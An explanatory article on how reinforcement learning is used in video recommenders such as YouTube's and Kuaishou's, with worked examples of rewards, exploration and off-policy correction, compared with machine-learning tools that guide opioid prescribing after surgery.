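# Reinforcement learning that exploits user behaviour in real time, in video recommendation and opioid prescribing after surgery

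## How reinforcement learning learns from people

Reinforcement learning (RL) is a branch of machine learning in which a system tries actions, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its choices to get more reward. Much of the research has used games, where a bad move harms nobody, but in other applications the system acts on people and its reward depends on how they respond. A video platform picks a clip, records how long the viewer stays, and changes what it picks later. A program that advises on painkillers after surgery could in principle learn the same way, by recommending doses and recording pain scores, though most opioid algorithms built so far only predict, advise or learn from old records. The worry in both settings is that a system that learns from people's responses may come to exploit their weaknesses.

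### The parts of the system

*Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (Gilbert, Dean and colleagues, 2022), a white paper from the University of California, Berkeley, explains the vocabulary of reinforcement learning with an imaginary video app. The app plays a video when the user opens it, and another each time the user swipes to skip or watches to the end. Each time, the app chooses which video to play, and that choice is its *action*. The *state* is the information the app has on record when it chooses, here the videos the user has watched and skipped. The *policy* is the rule the app uses to choose an action based on the state.

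An engineer could write a policy by hand, such as playing recent videos on the topic a person most often watches to the end. That rule would never find a new topic the person might like, and it would keep recommending the same topic long after they tired of it. With RL, the engineer specifies only the policy's general form (viewing history in, next video out) and the *reward*, for which total watch time is the obvious candidate. The app then recommends videos, measures how long people watch, and shifts the policy towards choices that led to more watch time. The engineer doesn't need to know beforehand why one sequence of videos keeps people watching and another doesn't.

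Minutes watched is a *proxy reward*, a measurable stand-in for something harder to measure, such as whether the viewer found the videos worthwhile. Choosing a proxy takes care even when the only aim is engagement. The *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025), from the Chinese short-video company Kuaishou, describes a recommender whose RL stage uses real viewers' playing time. Raw playing time favours long videos whatever their quality, so the engineers adjust it for length. The previous version learned from a separate model that scored videos in place of viewers, and the engineers saw a risk that the policy would learn quirks of that model that didn't matter to real viewers. The new system, which also had a redesigned network, raised time spent by 0.467% and 0.741% in trials on two apps with 400 million daily users.

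It is easier to see how the numbers in a reward determine behaviour in the case of a code editor. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, describes a tool that suggests a programmer's next edit and learns from whether the programmer accepts it. In a simplified version of the reward, an accepted suggestion scores 0.75, a rejected one scores −0.25, and showing nothing scores 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, showing the suggestion scores on average 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p), or p − 0.25. This is positive only when p is above 0.25, so the policy with the highest average score shows a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance exceeds 25%, although nobody wrote that threshold into it. The production reward is more complicated, but the model trained this way made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate.

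The *horizon* is how far into the future the system counts rewards when it values an action. Designers usually discount later rewards, so that an action's value is r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, with γ a little below 1. Suppose a sensational clip holds a viewer for four minutes, after which they close the app. A duller clip holds them for three minutes and leaves them willing to watch two more clips of three minutes each. If the app counts only the next video, the sensational clip scores higher, by 4 to 3. If it counts three videos with γ at 0.9, the duller clip scores 3 + 2.7 + 2.43 = 8.13, while the sensational clip still scores 4. The longer horizon seems better for the viewer in this example, but it would also favour any other clip that leaves people watching more afterwards, including one that leaves them anxious or hooked.

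Reinforcement learning differs from training a model only to predict. A predictive model learns from labelled examples, and its designers judge it by its accuracy. *TransAct* (Xia, Badani and colleagues, 2023) describes a ranking system at the image-sharing site Pinterest that estimates how likely a user is to click, save or hide each candidate image, and uses those estimates to order the page. A predictive model is accurate if it correctly forecasts that a viewer will leave after the next video, but an RL policy gets no reward for that forecast and does better only by picking a video that keeps the viewer there.

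Most recommenders have applied a hand-written rule to a model's predictions. In 2022, Gilbert and colleagues described the large social media sites this way, but noted a push towards RL inside Google. *RecoMind* (2025) said RL was still scarce in web-scale recommenders, partly because converting a working industrial pipeline is costly and risky. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) calls YouTube's recommender the clearest public example of RL in a mature production system.

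### Exploration, with numbers

A predictor can learn from any suitable data, but an RL system has to generate its own because people react only to what they see. If the app always played whatever had done best so far, it might never show a good topic again after a couple of unlucky early showings. So it sometimes has to choose topics whose results are still uncertain, which is called *exploration*.

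Suppose the app has shown topic A 50 times and viewers finished the video 60% of the time. It has shown topic B twice, and one of the two viewers finished. On the averages A is ahead, but two showings are very thin evidence. Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer (2002), in *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, analysed a rule that handles this by adding a bonus to each average. The bonus is √(2 ln N / n), where N is the number of showings overall and n the number for that topic:

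- Topic A: 0.60 + √(2 ln 52 / 50) ≈ 0.60 + 0.40 = 1.00
- Topic B: 0.50 + √(2 ln 52 / 2) ≈ 0.50 + 1.99 = 2.49

The app shows B. The score of 2.49 is a deliberately generous upper limit, not a forecast of how often people finish, which cannot exceed 1. The bonus shrinks as evidence comes in. If viewers kept finishing B about half the time, the app would go back to A once it had shown B roughly 33 times in total. If every further viewer skipped B, the app would still show it about nine more times before going back to A.

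Those nine viewers get a worse video so that the app can learn. Auer and colleagues proved that under their rule the expected number of worse videos shown grows only with the logarithm of the total number shown, whereas a rule that explores at a fixed random rate keeps showing them at that rate indefinitely. Trial and error is much harder to justify on patients, in large part because nine badly chosen opioid doses can do far more harm than nine dull videos.

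In reinforcement learning, *exploitation* means choosing the action that currently looks best (topic A, before the bonus), and the term doesn't imply wrongdoing. Exploiting a person means gaining from their weakness or predictable response in a way that wrongs or harms them, and a system can do either without the other.

### Single choices, sequences and old records

The rule in the example treats all viewers alike, whereas a *contextual bandit* also uses information about who is watching. *A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2010) describes one designed for the news panel on Yahoo's front page. The bandit uses features of the visitor and of each available article, picks the article with the highest optimistic estimate, receives 1 for a click and 0 otherwise, and updates its estimates for that article. On a log of more than 33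 million events, it got 12.5% more clicks than a bandit that ignored the features. The researchers measured this by replaying recorded traffic in which articles had been chosen at random, not in a live trial.

A contextual bandit treats each visit as independent and ignores how the article it shows today affects later visits, so it would pick the sensational clip in the example above every time. Full RL accounts for how an action affects the next state, and therefore all the rewards that follow. Gilbert and colleagues conclude that bandit algorithms are not optimised to manipulate, since they cannot plan over a sequence of steps. This seems right about planning, but it is less reassuring about people who are already vulnerable, because a bandit can still learn which kinds of visitor click on which kinds of bait.

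The other division concerns where the data come from. In *online learning*, the system learns from responses that arrive while it is in use. In *offline learning*, which Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020) set out in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, it learns only from existing data. Healthcare is one of the fields they hope it will serve, and its appeal there is that nobody receives an experimental dose. The drawback is that the system cannot test its estimates by trying new doses. If the records contain few patients who got a low dose, the estimated value of a low dose rests on those few. Gilbert and colleagues add that a policy learned from one batch of records can become outdated as conditions change.

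Many systems fall between the two. An older policy serves people and logs their responses, engineers train a new policy on the log, and the new policy goes live and produces the next log. Because the older policy chose what people saw, the engineers reweight the logged data to suit the new one, a step called *off-policy correction*. Interconnects' *Constructing Axes for Reinforcement Learning Policy*, an essay on regulating RL, suggests restricting some uses to offline learning because occasional updates slow the feedback loop between the system and people.

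### What "real time" can mean

A recommender can respond to people at very different speeds, and companies use the phrase "real time" for more than one of them.

The quickest form is reaction within a session. Pinterest's ranking model reads a user's latest 100 actions at each request, so the page can change within moments of a click. This changes the model's input but not the model itself, so no learning takes place. Xia and colleagues found that training on all of a user's recent actions could produce a "rabbit hole effect", in which the page fills with more of whatever the user has just acted on. To counter this, they hid a random stretch of recent activity, up to 24 hours long, during training.

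Retraining within hours does change the model. *Monolith* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2022) describes a system at ByteDance, TikTok's parent company, that feeds users' actions straight into training. It updates the live parameters for particular users and items every few minutes, and the slower-moving general weights once a day. In a simulation on public advertising data, the model's chance of ranking a clicked advert above an unclicked one was 79.66% with updates every five hours, 79.78% with hourly updates and 79.80% with half-hourly ones, against about 79.4% with no updates. Updating every five hours gave most of the gain, and going from hourly to half-hourly updates added almost nothing. In a live test on one of the company's advertising models, the benefit over batch training was much larger, between 14% and 18% on each of seven days. Monolith trains predictors, but RL can also update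 a model within hours. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes a coding assistant that learns from its users' reactions and can be updated every five hours.

Language models were usually retrained over months when Cursor, the company behind both coding tools, described its own faster retraining loop. A hospital policy learned from old records might change even more slowly, or never.

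"Real time" can fairly mean reacting within a session or, more loosely, retraining within hours, but not retraining over months. The boundary between reacting and learning is not perfectly sharp, because a system can also learn about one person during a session. *Real-time and personalized product recommendations for large e-commerce platforms* (2025) describes a design in which a shared model retrains weekly, while a small network for each shopper adapts after every five interactions, in about a tenth of a second.

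The difference matters for any claim that a system exploits people in real time. An app with a fixed policy can respond to what a user did a minute ago, as long as it receives that behaviour as input. The claim that the app changed its policy because of what she did is much stronger, since this would require fast retraining. Slow retraining doesn't guarantee safety, however, because a policy that has not changed for six months can still exploit a user's loneliness within seconds if its earlier training on other people rewarded it for doing so.

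### Three kinds of feedback

Gilbert and colleagues sort a system's responses by what changes, as well as by how quickly the system responds. Their three categories make arguments about what RL does to people much clearer.

In *control feedback*, a fixed policy reacts to the current state. A thermostat does this when it turns on the furnace in a cold room. The video app does it when it switches to football after a viewer swipes past two cookery videos. The white paper's medical example is a fixed dosing schedule that doctors follow to adjust a drug according to the patient's progress, so the dose changes from patient to patient and week to week.

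*Behavioural feedback* is the loop in which responses to past actions change the policy. *Designing societally beneficial reinforcement learning systems* (Lambert, Snoswell and colleagues, 2022), a shorter account by the same team, describes a smart thermostat that analyses past temperatures and heats more aggressively in winter. In the white paper's video example, someone starts watching violent extremist content on YouTube and the system learns to offer more of it. This raises the question of who is then responsible for what that person sees. A medical counterpart would be a hospital program that decides how many opioid tablets each surgical patient takes home, then uses recorded pain scores and refill requests to revise its dosing rule.

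*Exogenous feedback* is a change that the system causes in the world around it but that its model leaves out. YouTube's creators may turn to outrage and conspiracy because the recommender rewards attention. Surgeons might start writing smaller first prescriptions if they trust the program to catch anyone in pain. Patients would then reach the program in more pain than those it had learned from, and its rule would fit them badly.

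Designers decide which effects to include in the model and which to leave outside it. A contextual bandit doesn't model boredom, so when viewers tire of a topic, the algorithm treats the change as external. A system with a longer horizon might include boredom and plan around it. Researchers have also tried recommenders that consider what keeps video creators, as well as viewers, on the platform. Widening the model lets designers deal with effects that would otherwise go unnoticed, but it also lets the system optimise more of people's lives. This is one reason Gilbert and colleagues want designers to document such choices in Reward Reports.

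These loops also occur without RL. A celebrity's face in a thumbnail may at first predict clicks well. Once a recommender favours such thumbnails, people put famous faces on poor videos, the correlation weakens, and engineers retrain the predictor on the altered data. The system's outputs have changed people's behaviour, which has in turn changed the system, without any RL algorithm. In RL, the loop is part of the design. The algorithm tries actions on people to learn from the results, and if its horizon is long enough, the change it produces in them counts towards its reward.

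## How YouTube's recommender learns from its viewers

*Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System* (Chen, Beutel and colleagues, 2019) describes an RL system that Google was already using to choose videos on YouTube. It explains the mathematics and reports a series of tests on live viewers. YouTube has changed a great deal since, but the paper still shows better than any other how state, policy and reward fit together in a real product.

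YouTube assembles a page of recommendations in stages. Programs called candidate generators each pick a short list of videos from the whole catalogue, a large model predicts how the viewer would respond to each one, and a ranking step uses the predictions to order them. Chen and colleagues built one of many candidate generators, using an RL policy to pick the videos. A separate model scored and ranked its picks before viewers saw them on the homepage or beside the video they were watching, so the policy alone didn't determine what anyone saw.

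### From watch history to one video in millions

The generator summarises each viewer as a list of numbers, called the state. A recurrent neural network, which reads a sequence one step at a time, updates the numbers with each video the person watches. The network also takes in the page, the device and the time. Recommendations that the viewer ignored don't change the state. Engineers don't assign meanings to the numbers, which could come to encode a liking for football or a habit of watching late at night if either helps the policy earn reward.

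Each of the millions of videos has its own list of numbers, and the policy scores a video by how well its list matches the viewer's. A formula called a softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

π(a | s) = exp(s·vₐ / T) / Σ exp(s·vₐ′ / T)

Here π(a | s) is the probability of recommending video a to a viewer in state s, vₐ is that video's list of numbers, and the sum runs over every video. When the temperature T is low, the policy nearly always picks the best match, and when T is very high, it picks almost at random.

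REINFORCE, the learning algorithm in the paper's title, adjusts all these numbers. For each recommendation in the log, it computes

R × ∇ log π(a | s)

and moves the network's parameters in that direction. The second part, ∇ log π, is the adjustment that makes the recommended video more likely for viewers in that state. R, the reward that followed, sets the size of the push. A video that led to a lot of viewing gets a big push, and one that the viewer didn't click gets none. Because the probabilities must add up to 1, every push for one video takes something from the rest.

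Chen and colleagues calculated R by adding up rewards over the 4 to 10 hours after a recommendation so that, unlike in a contextual bandit, the recommended video was also credited with what the person did afterwards.

### Learning from choices that other systems made

In this simple form, REINFORCE works properly only if the policy in training also chose the videos in the log. At YouTube it hadn't, because the engineers collected data every few hours and adjusted the policy many times before releasing a new version, and because much of the log came from other recommenders. A video that those recommenders favoured would collect many pushes just because many viewers had seen it.

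The remedy is to multiply each push by π/β, where π is the probability that the new policy would choose that video for that viewer and β is the probability that the older systems would. Suppose the older systems picked a documentary 2% of the time for viewers in some state, and the new policy would pick it 6% of the time. The log holds a third as many examples as the new policy would have produced, so each one counts three times.

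Nobody had recorded β. Some of the other recommenders were outside the team's control, and some always made the same choice in the same situation. Chen and colleagues therefore trained a second softmax to estimate β from the log. They also capped the weight at e³ (about 20) so that a few rare picks with lucky results couldn't dominate the training. When they raised the cap to e⁵ (about 148), viewing time fell by 0.52%.

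Chen and colleagues deliberately left the correction incomplete. A full version would also reweight every later recommendation to that viewer and account for the different states that the new policy leads people into, but these extra terms can make the estimates very erratic. The reward credited to a video is therefore roughly the reward that followed when the older systems chose the later videos. This makes it harder for the policy to learn a long sequence of steps that increases the reward only if all of them are carried out, though it might still build one up over many rounds of release and retraining.

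A small simulation in the paper shows why the weight matters. It has ten items, with rewards from 1 to 10. The old policy chooses the worst item 10 times in 55 and the best item once in 55. Without the weight, learning settles on probabilities proportional to reward times β. In units of 1/55, that product is 10 × 1 for the best item, 1 × 10 for the worst, and 30 for each of the two in the middle, out of a total of 220. The best item therefore gets 4.5%, the same as the worst, while the two middle items get 13.6% each. The average reward is 5.5, no better than choosing at random. With the weight, the policy learns to choose the best item every time, whatever the old policy preferred. The simulated viewers never change, so the simulation tests only whether the method recovers from skewed records.

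### Filling a whole page

A policy that puts all its probability on the single best item works poorly when a page has to show several. In another simulation, the policy must recommend two of ten items. One item earns 10, another earns 9, and the other eight earn 1 each. With the π/β weight alone, nearly all the probability ends up on the item worth 10. The policy barely distinguishes the item worth 9 from those worth 1, so the second recommendation is close to random.

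Chen and colleagues fixed this by changing what the policy optimises. If the system draws K times from the policy and removes duplicates, a video's chance of appearing somewhere on the page is 1 − (1 − π)^K. Training on that chance, in place of π itself, multiplies each push by

K(1 − π)^(K−1)

With K at 16, the multiplier is about 13.8 for a video whose π is 0.01. Such a video would appear on only 15% of pages, so there is plenty to gain from promoting it. At a π of 0.2, the video already appears on 97% of pages, so the multiplier drops to 0.56 and the spare probability can go to other videos the viewer might like. The derivation assumes that a viewer responds to at most one video per page and that a video's value doesn't depend on the videos around it. These assumptions are convenient but surely not quite true.

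### What the live tests found

Chen and colleagues tested each addition on YouTube's viewers. Every test compared versions of the same generator with the same reward, so the results measure the effects of the additions and provide little evidence of how RL compares with other methods. Each successful version became the starting point for the next test, so the percentages can't be added together.

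The engineers first tested exploration by letting the policy draw videos at random according to its probabilities, instead of always taking the most probable ones. This made no significant difference to viewing time. They limited the draws to videos that the policy already rated fairly highly, because wholly random picks could have been inappropriate. They then tested whether the more varied data improved training. They split users into groups of 90%, 5% and 5%, and showed the random draws to only one of the small groups. One model learned from the large group and the small group without random draws, and the other from the large group and the small group with them. Both had the same amount of data, but the model with the exploratory data raised viewing time by 0.07%.

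The π/β correction nearly tripled the share of nominations that went to videos the old model hadn't favoured. Viewing time didn't change significantly, but people watched 0.53% more videos. Chen and colleagues took this as a sign of more enjoyment. That seems generous, since the same time spread over more videos means slightly less time on each.

The top-K multiplier had the largest effect, raising viewing time by 0.85% while the number of videos viewed fell by 0.16%. For someone who watches an hour a day, that is about 30 extra seconds. A later five-day test supported the result, as viewing time fell by 0.66% when K was cut from 16 to 1 and by 0.35% when it was cut to 2. More viewing time does not necessarily mean that viewers were better off.

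### How quickly YouTube responds to a viewer

During these tests the model trained continuously on viewing data less than 24 hours old. What someone watched on Monday evening could therefore change the policy by Tuesday, but only as one example among a vast number, and the changed policy applied to everyone. This is real time only in the loose sense of retraining within hours. Chen and colleagues said explicitly that they couldn't update the policy immediately. Recommendations could still change sooner, because each new video altered the viewer's state.

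Another limit is the time horizon over which reward was counted. A recommendation earned reward for keeping someone watching all evening, but not for bringing them back the following week.

*Uncovering the Interaction Equation* (Habib, Stoldt and colleagues, 2024), an outside audit, estimated how strongly YouTube's homepage reacts to what viewers do. Its automated accounts first liked a set of cooking videos so that they all had the same starting point. Each account then repeated one action five times on a new topic, waiting 20 minutes after each. The topics were fitness, elections and the Kansas City Chiefs, an American football team. Compared with control accounts, opening five videos raised the topic's share of the homepage by 17.49 percentage points on average, and liking five videos raised it by 21.25. Subscribing to channels added 4.34 points, and searching had no significant effect.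 The homepage reacted most strongly to elections, where liking five videos raised the topic's share by 34.39 points.

The accounts had to open a video before they could like it, so the like itself seems to have added only about 4 points to the effect of viewing. People who never press a button therefore influence their homepage almost as much as people who do. The accounts had almost no viewing history, so someone with years of it would probably see smaller shifts. The audit cannot show that YouTube's policy changed, because a fixed policy given a new watch history would produce the same result.

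YouTube has a system whose policy changes within the hour. *Online Matching* (Yi, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2023) describes a contextual bandit that searches for good videos among recent uploads, which have too little history for slower methods to judge. It extends the algorithm that Li and colleagues designed for Yahoo's front page. A conventional model, refreshed daily, groups viewers with similar tastes into 15,000 to 30,000 clusters and pairs each cluster with new videos that might suit it. The bandit keeps a running estimate for each pairing and adds the usual bonus for uncertainty. The bonus is infinite for a video that nobody has tried, so the bandit ranks untried videos first.

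In the main test, at most 2% of traffic went to exploration, and the remaining viewers were shown the new videos that had done well in exploration. The median time between a viewer seeing an exploratory video and the policy being updated with the response was 45 minutes, including time spent watching. When Yi and colleagues added a 20-minute delay, the total reward from exploratory videos fell by 11.82%, and with a 40-minute delay it fell by 22.84%.

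In the largest version of the test, viewers outside the exploration group engaged 8.33% more with new videos, and their satisfied engagement overall rose by 0.15%. Satisfied engagement fell by 0.19% within the exploration group, but that group made up only 2% of traffic, so the loss averages about 0.004% across all viewers.

An ordinary trial can miss part of the effect of exploration because both groups of viewers share one catalogue, so a video that one group discovers soon reaches the other. *Long-Term Value of Exploration* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2023) studied the design of such experiments in its own right. Yi and colleagues divided the videos as well as the viewers, so that discoveries in one part of the catalogue couldn't affect another. In that test, more new videos gained an audience, while overall engagement fell by 0.05%.

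Of YouTube's published systems, Online Matching comes closest to learning from people in real time. It revises its estimate of how well a video suits a cluster of viewers within the hour, but it has no separate rule for each person. Like other bandits, it also doesn't plan over a sequence of recommendations.

### RL moves into the ranking

Candidate generators suggest videos, but the ranking step largely determines which ones people see. SlateQ, published by Ie and colleagues in 2019, was an early RL method for choosing a whole page of videos, or slate. Its central assumption, as Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) explain in *Learned Ranking Function*, is that a page affects the future only through the video the viewer clicks. The long-term value of a page is then the sum, over its videos, of each video's chance of a click times the value that follows a click. This lets the system estimate values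 video by video instead of learning one for every possible combination. According to Wu and colleagues, SlateQ's weakness was that it ignored how a video's position affects its chance of a click.

Their own system, which YouTube introduced on its watch page and then on the homepage and Shorts (its feed of short videos), keeps the assumption and adds a simple model of someone reading down the page. At each video the person clicks, moves on to the next, or abandons the page. Wu and colleagues proved that, under this model, the best order ranks videos by

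p(click) / (p(click) + p(leave)) × lift

where lift is the extra long-term reward from a click, compared with the viewer abandoning the page. Suppose video A has a 10% chance of a click, a 10% chance of driving the viewer away and a lift of 4. Its score is 0.5 × 4 = 2. Video B has a 6% chance of a click, a 2% chance of driving the viewer away and a lift of 3, which gives 0.75 × 3 = 2.25. B goes first, although A is more clickable and worth more when someone does click.

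Lift takes into account that a person who abandons one page may come back through another. When the engineers set the value of abandonment to zero, the ranking was credited with viewing that would have happened anyway. The watch page's own contribution to the main metric rose by 0.2%, but the metric for YouTube as a whole fell by 0.46%.

The Learned Ranking Function is *on-policy*: it learns from pages that its own current policy arranged, so it needs no π/β weight. Each version trains on the past few days' data from about 1% of traffic. It has only about 10,000 parameters, because a much larger model supplies it with predictions about the viewer. The first version beat YouTube's previous hand-built ranking formula by a small but statistically significant 0.21% (95% confidence interval 0.04% to 0.38%). The 2019 tests had no such comparison with a non-RL method. Adding the model of someone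 reading down the page brought a further 0.66%.

Those percentages refer to a long-term measure of user satisfaction, not viewing time. For its definition, Wu and colleagues cite work by Christakopoulou and colleagues, who described satisfaction rewards for YouTube's REINFORCE recommender in 2021. The measure is still a proxy, although satisfaction sounds like a better target than viewing time.

YouTube was still using RL in 2026. *Learned Cross-Task Relationships in Multi-Task Models* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes the homepage's ranking model as on-policy RL. It also describes an RL policy that decides whether to send someone a notification, which is more intrusive than ranking the homepage because it reaches people who haven't opened the app. The engineers gave this policy ten more predictions about how the person would respond, such as the chance that they would both open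 the notification and visit YouTube. With the new version, YouTube sent 7.21% fewer notifications and people clicked on a 7.67% larger share of them. Opt-outs fell by 1.05%, and the number of people using YouTube each day rose by 0.17%.

Software now also revises the reward. *Self-Evolving Recommendation System* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes agents, built on Google's Gemini language model, that propose changes to an RL ranking model at YouTube. One agent searches the viewing logs for patterns, such as longer watch times on videos that people share, and drafts new formulas for the reward. Another chooses which drafts to try on live viewers. YouTube has put several of the agents' changes to the ranking model into full use. The policy learns to earn the reward, while in a slower loop the agents rewrite the reward to suit YouTube's main business metrics. People still choose the final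 measures of success and the limits on side effects.

### The Gemini recommenders

YouTube has also adapted Gemini to pick videos directly, creating the Large Recommender Model (LRM), which Tandon (2025) introduced in the talk *Teaching Gemini to Speak YouTube*. Each video gets a short code derived from its title, description, sound and images, and similar videos have codes that begin the same way. The model learns to continue a person's watch history with the code of another video, much as a language model continues a sentence. By the time of the talk, YouTube had launched LRM for nominating candidate videos and was experimenting with it for ranking them. YouTube trains the model on new data over days and hours, because many viewers would be annoyed if it couldn't recommend a star's latest music video.

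The technical details are in a paper by He, Heldt and colleagues (2025), in *PLUM*, with Tandon among them. After general training on codes, text and watch histories, the model learns from videos that people clicked, by minimising

−r × log P(code of the clicked video)

where r is a hand-made score for the click. This looks a lot like REINFORCE, which also multiplies a reward by a log-probability. But r scores a single click and includes nothing that happens in the hours afterwards. There is no π/β weight and no deliberate exploration. He and colleagues call the method supervised fine-tuning, and they describe no RL step. LRM and PLUM are therefore best classed as predictors whose training favours rewarding clicks.

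The ten-item simulation suggests this is risky, because uncorrected training on logs tends to favour whatever the existing recommenders already show. In practice, PLUM recommended a wider range of videos than the older model. The number of different videos that made up 95% of what it showed was 2.6 times as high for long videos and 13 times as high for Shorts. When He and colleagues added PLUM's picks to the candidate pool, views rose by 0.80% for long videos and 0.39% for Shorts, compared with giving the older model the same extra room in the pool.

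These are YouTube's main published systems, apart from SlateQ:

| System | Job | RL? | How fresh its learning is |
|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE generator (Chen and colleagues) | Nominates videos | Yes, from logs of older policies | Data under 24 hours old |
| Online Matching (Yi and colleagues) | Finds good new videos | Yes, a contextual bandit | Median of 45 minutes |
| Learned Ranking Function (Wu and colleagues) | Orders the page | Yes, on-policy | Continuous, on the past few days' data |
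| Notification policy (Zhang and colleagues) | Decides whether to notify | Yes | Not published |
| LRM and PLUM (Tandon; He and colleagues) | Nominate videos | No RL step described | Days and hours |

On a homepage, supervised learning may select a video that an RL model then puts at the top, so a viewer cannot tell which kind of learning is responsible for the recommendation.

### Where Kuaishou uses RL

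Kuaishou's OneRec also generates codes for videos, but its engineers apply RL to the generating model itself. *Learning from Unreachable Rewards* (2026) describes the original version's training as repeated preference alignment, which teaches a model to favour outputs that score well over those that score badly. In OneRec-V2, how long real viewers play a clip directly trains the model that suggests the next one. In the YouTube designs published since 2024, RL is mostly used later, to rank videos that other models have already found.

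Like Kuaishou, other companies and academic researchers now routinely follow supervised training with RL in recommenders of this kind, according to *Better Rankers, Worse Retrievers* (2026). The paper's warning is that RL can improve a model's ranking while making it worse at retrieval. A candidate generator succeeds if the person's next video is anywhere among the hundreds it passes on, but researchers seldom check how RL affects lists that long. The cause may be similar to what happened in Chen and colleagues' two-item simulation, where learning gave almost all the probability to one favourite and left little for the runner-up. If the same thing happens in live products, YouTube has a practical reason to let supervised learning find the candidates and use RL only to rank them.

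## How opioid algorithms learn from patients

When a patient goes home after an operation, someone on the surgical team has to decide how many opioid tablets to send with them, without knowing how much pain they will have over the following week. A patient given too few will be in pain, while extra tablets make it easier to keep taking opioids after the wound has healed, and the patient or someone else may take the leftovers later. The surgeon may never learn whether the number was right, whereas YouTube's recommender soon gets feedback on its guesses.

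Both mistakes are common. At least one in three adults has moderate to severe pain on the first day after discharge, and the figure rises to 58% in the following weeks, according to Aljohani, Alghamdi and Forget (2026), in *Digital health technologies and artificial intelligence for shared decision making*. Yet Kennedy, Marwaha and colleagues (2022), in *Machine learning nonresponse adjustment of patient-reported opioid consumption data*, found that median opioid consumption was only 36% of the median prescription for the ten most common operations at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, a teaching hospital in Boston. Patients vary so much that one standard prescription per operation will be too big for many and too small for some.

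*Persistent opioid use* is continued use for months after surgery, beyond normal recovery. According to Mayo Clinic's summary of a research project on pain care, hundreds of thousands of Americans have unintended prolonged use after surgery. The percentage of patients affected is harder to give because studies define prolonged use differently. Kunze, Polce and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning Algorithms Predict Prolonged Opioid Use in Opioid-Naïve Primary Hip Arthroscopy*, counted anyone who asked for at least one refill after keyhole hip surgery. By that definition, a patient who runs out on day six and asks for ten more tablets is a prolonged user. In a study of 1,333 day-surgery patients that Aljohani and colleagues review, 10.8% refilled their prescription within two weeks. All of them would meet the refill definition, but two weeks is too soon to tell whether any became persistent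 users in the usual sense.

Rates also depend on whether a study includes people who took opioids before surgery, and on whether it counts tablets collected from a pharmacy or tablets swallowed. The definition would strongly affect what a learning algorithm learned to do. For example, an algorithm rewarded for preventing refill requests could succeed by sending everyone home with more tablets.

### Predicting how many tablets a patient will take

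Beth Israel Deaconess has a tool meant to improve the first guess. *Design, implementation, and clinical impact of a machine learning—assisted intervention bundle* (Marwaha, Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues, 2022) presented it to other hospitals, and *BIDMC-Designed Machine Learning-Assisted Model Improves Overprescribing and Under Prescribing Opioids, Researchers Show* (Mitchell, 2022) described it for the public.

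The tool relies on records of how much of the prescription each patient took, which hospitals don't usually collect. Researchers began phoning patients in October 2017 and switched to text messages linking to a web survey in 2019. By August 2021 they had consumption data for nearly 11,000 patients. A model combines these data with health records to predict how much a given patient will take after a given operation, and the doctor sees the prediction when the patient is about to leave. The best predictors are the amount of opioid the patient took in hospital, any history of cannabis or tobacco use, age, body mass index and opioid use before surgery.

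Since 2019, the hospital's software has also emailed doctors whenever they prescribe more than the 75th percentile of consumption for that operation, as Beaulieu-Jones, Marwaha and colleagues (2023) explain in *Comparing Rationale for Opioid Prescribing Decisions after Surgery with Subsequent Patient Consumption*. If three-quarters of hernia patients took 12 tablets or fewer, for example, a prescription for 20 would trigger an email. The email shows the consumption figures and invites the doctor to explain the prescription.

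The model forecasts opioid consumption but doesn't learn by trying different doses, so none of this is reinforcement learning. The near-real-time feedback the hospital describes is the emails to doctors. The system still forms a loop, because patients' answers set the threshold, the threshold influences prescriptions, and each prescription limits how much the next patient can take and report.

Because of that limit, the loop can lower the threshold more easily than raise it. The text-message survey asks how many tablets remain from the original prescription, so someone who went home with 12 cannot report taking 15. Suppose every doctor prescribed exactly the 75th percentile, 12 tablets. If patients later needed fewer, they would report taking fewer and the threshold would fall. If they later needed more, a quarter of them or more would report taking all 12, and the threshold would stay at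 12. Beth Israel's doctors can still exceed the threshold, and those larger prescriptions are in effect the exploration that keeps the survey informative about people who need more.

Doctors often exceed the threshold. Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues counted 2,013 prescriptions above it, 29.4% of the opioid prescriptions in their study. When doctors gave a reason, 34% cited the patient's characteristics and another 34% cited the senior surgeon's preference. Many of these prescriptions look excessive in hindsight, since 35.2% of the patients took no opioids after discharge and a further 21.5% took less than half of what they had. However, 39.9% were unusually heavy users. If that means users above the 75th percentile, only about a quarter of patients in general would qualify, so the doctors seem to have noticed something that the threshold doesn't account for. Part of the difference may be because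 people with more tablets can take more.

Mitchell reports that over two years oversized prescriptions became smaller and less frequent, and that the volume of surplus tablets dropped significantly. He gives no figures for these changes and mentions no comparison group. A comparison is important because American doctors had been trying for years to prescribe fewer opioids, so some of the decline would probably have happened anyway.

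Results from similar schemes depend heavily on how researchers tested them. *Impact of automated alerts on discharge opioid overprescribing after general surgery* compared patients before and after a hospital introduced alerts and staff education. Overprescribing fell from 48% to 3%, with no change in the share of patients who got additional opioids in the next two weeks. *Peer Comparison or Guideline-Based Feedback and Postsurgery Opioid Prescriptions* was a randomised trial of emails to surgeons. At the start, 37% of prescriptions were above the guideline. The emails cut that share by only about 5 percentage points relative to usual care, and by about 10 in the last four months. *Best Practice Alerts Informed by Inpatient Opioid Intake to Reduce Opioid Prescribing* (Rolfzen, Wick and Mascha, 2023), a randomised trial of alerts based on the opioids patients took in hospital, found no reduction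 in prescribing. The three schemes were different, so study design doesn't fully explain the gap between 45 points and 5. Still, a cautious estimate of the effect of Beth Israel's emails would be closer to the randomised results.

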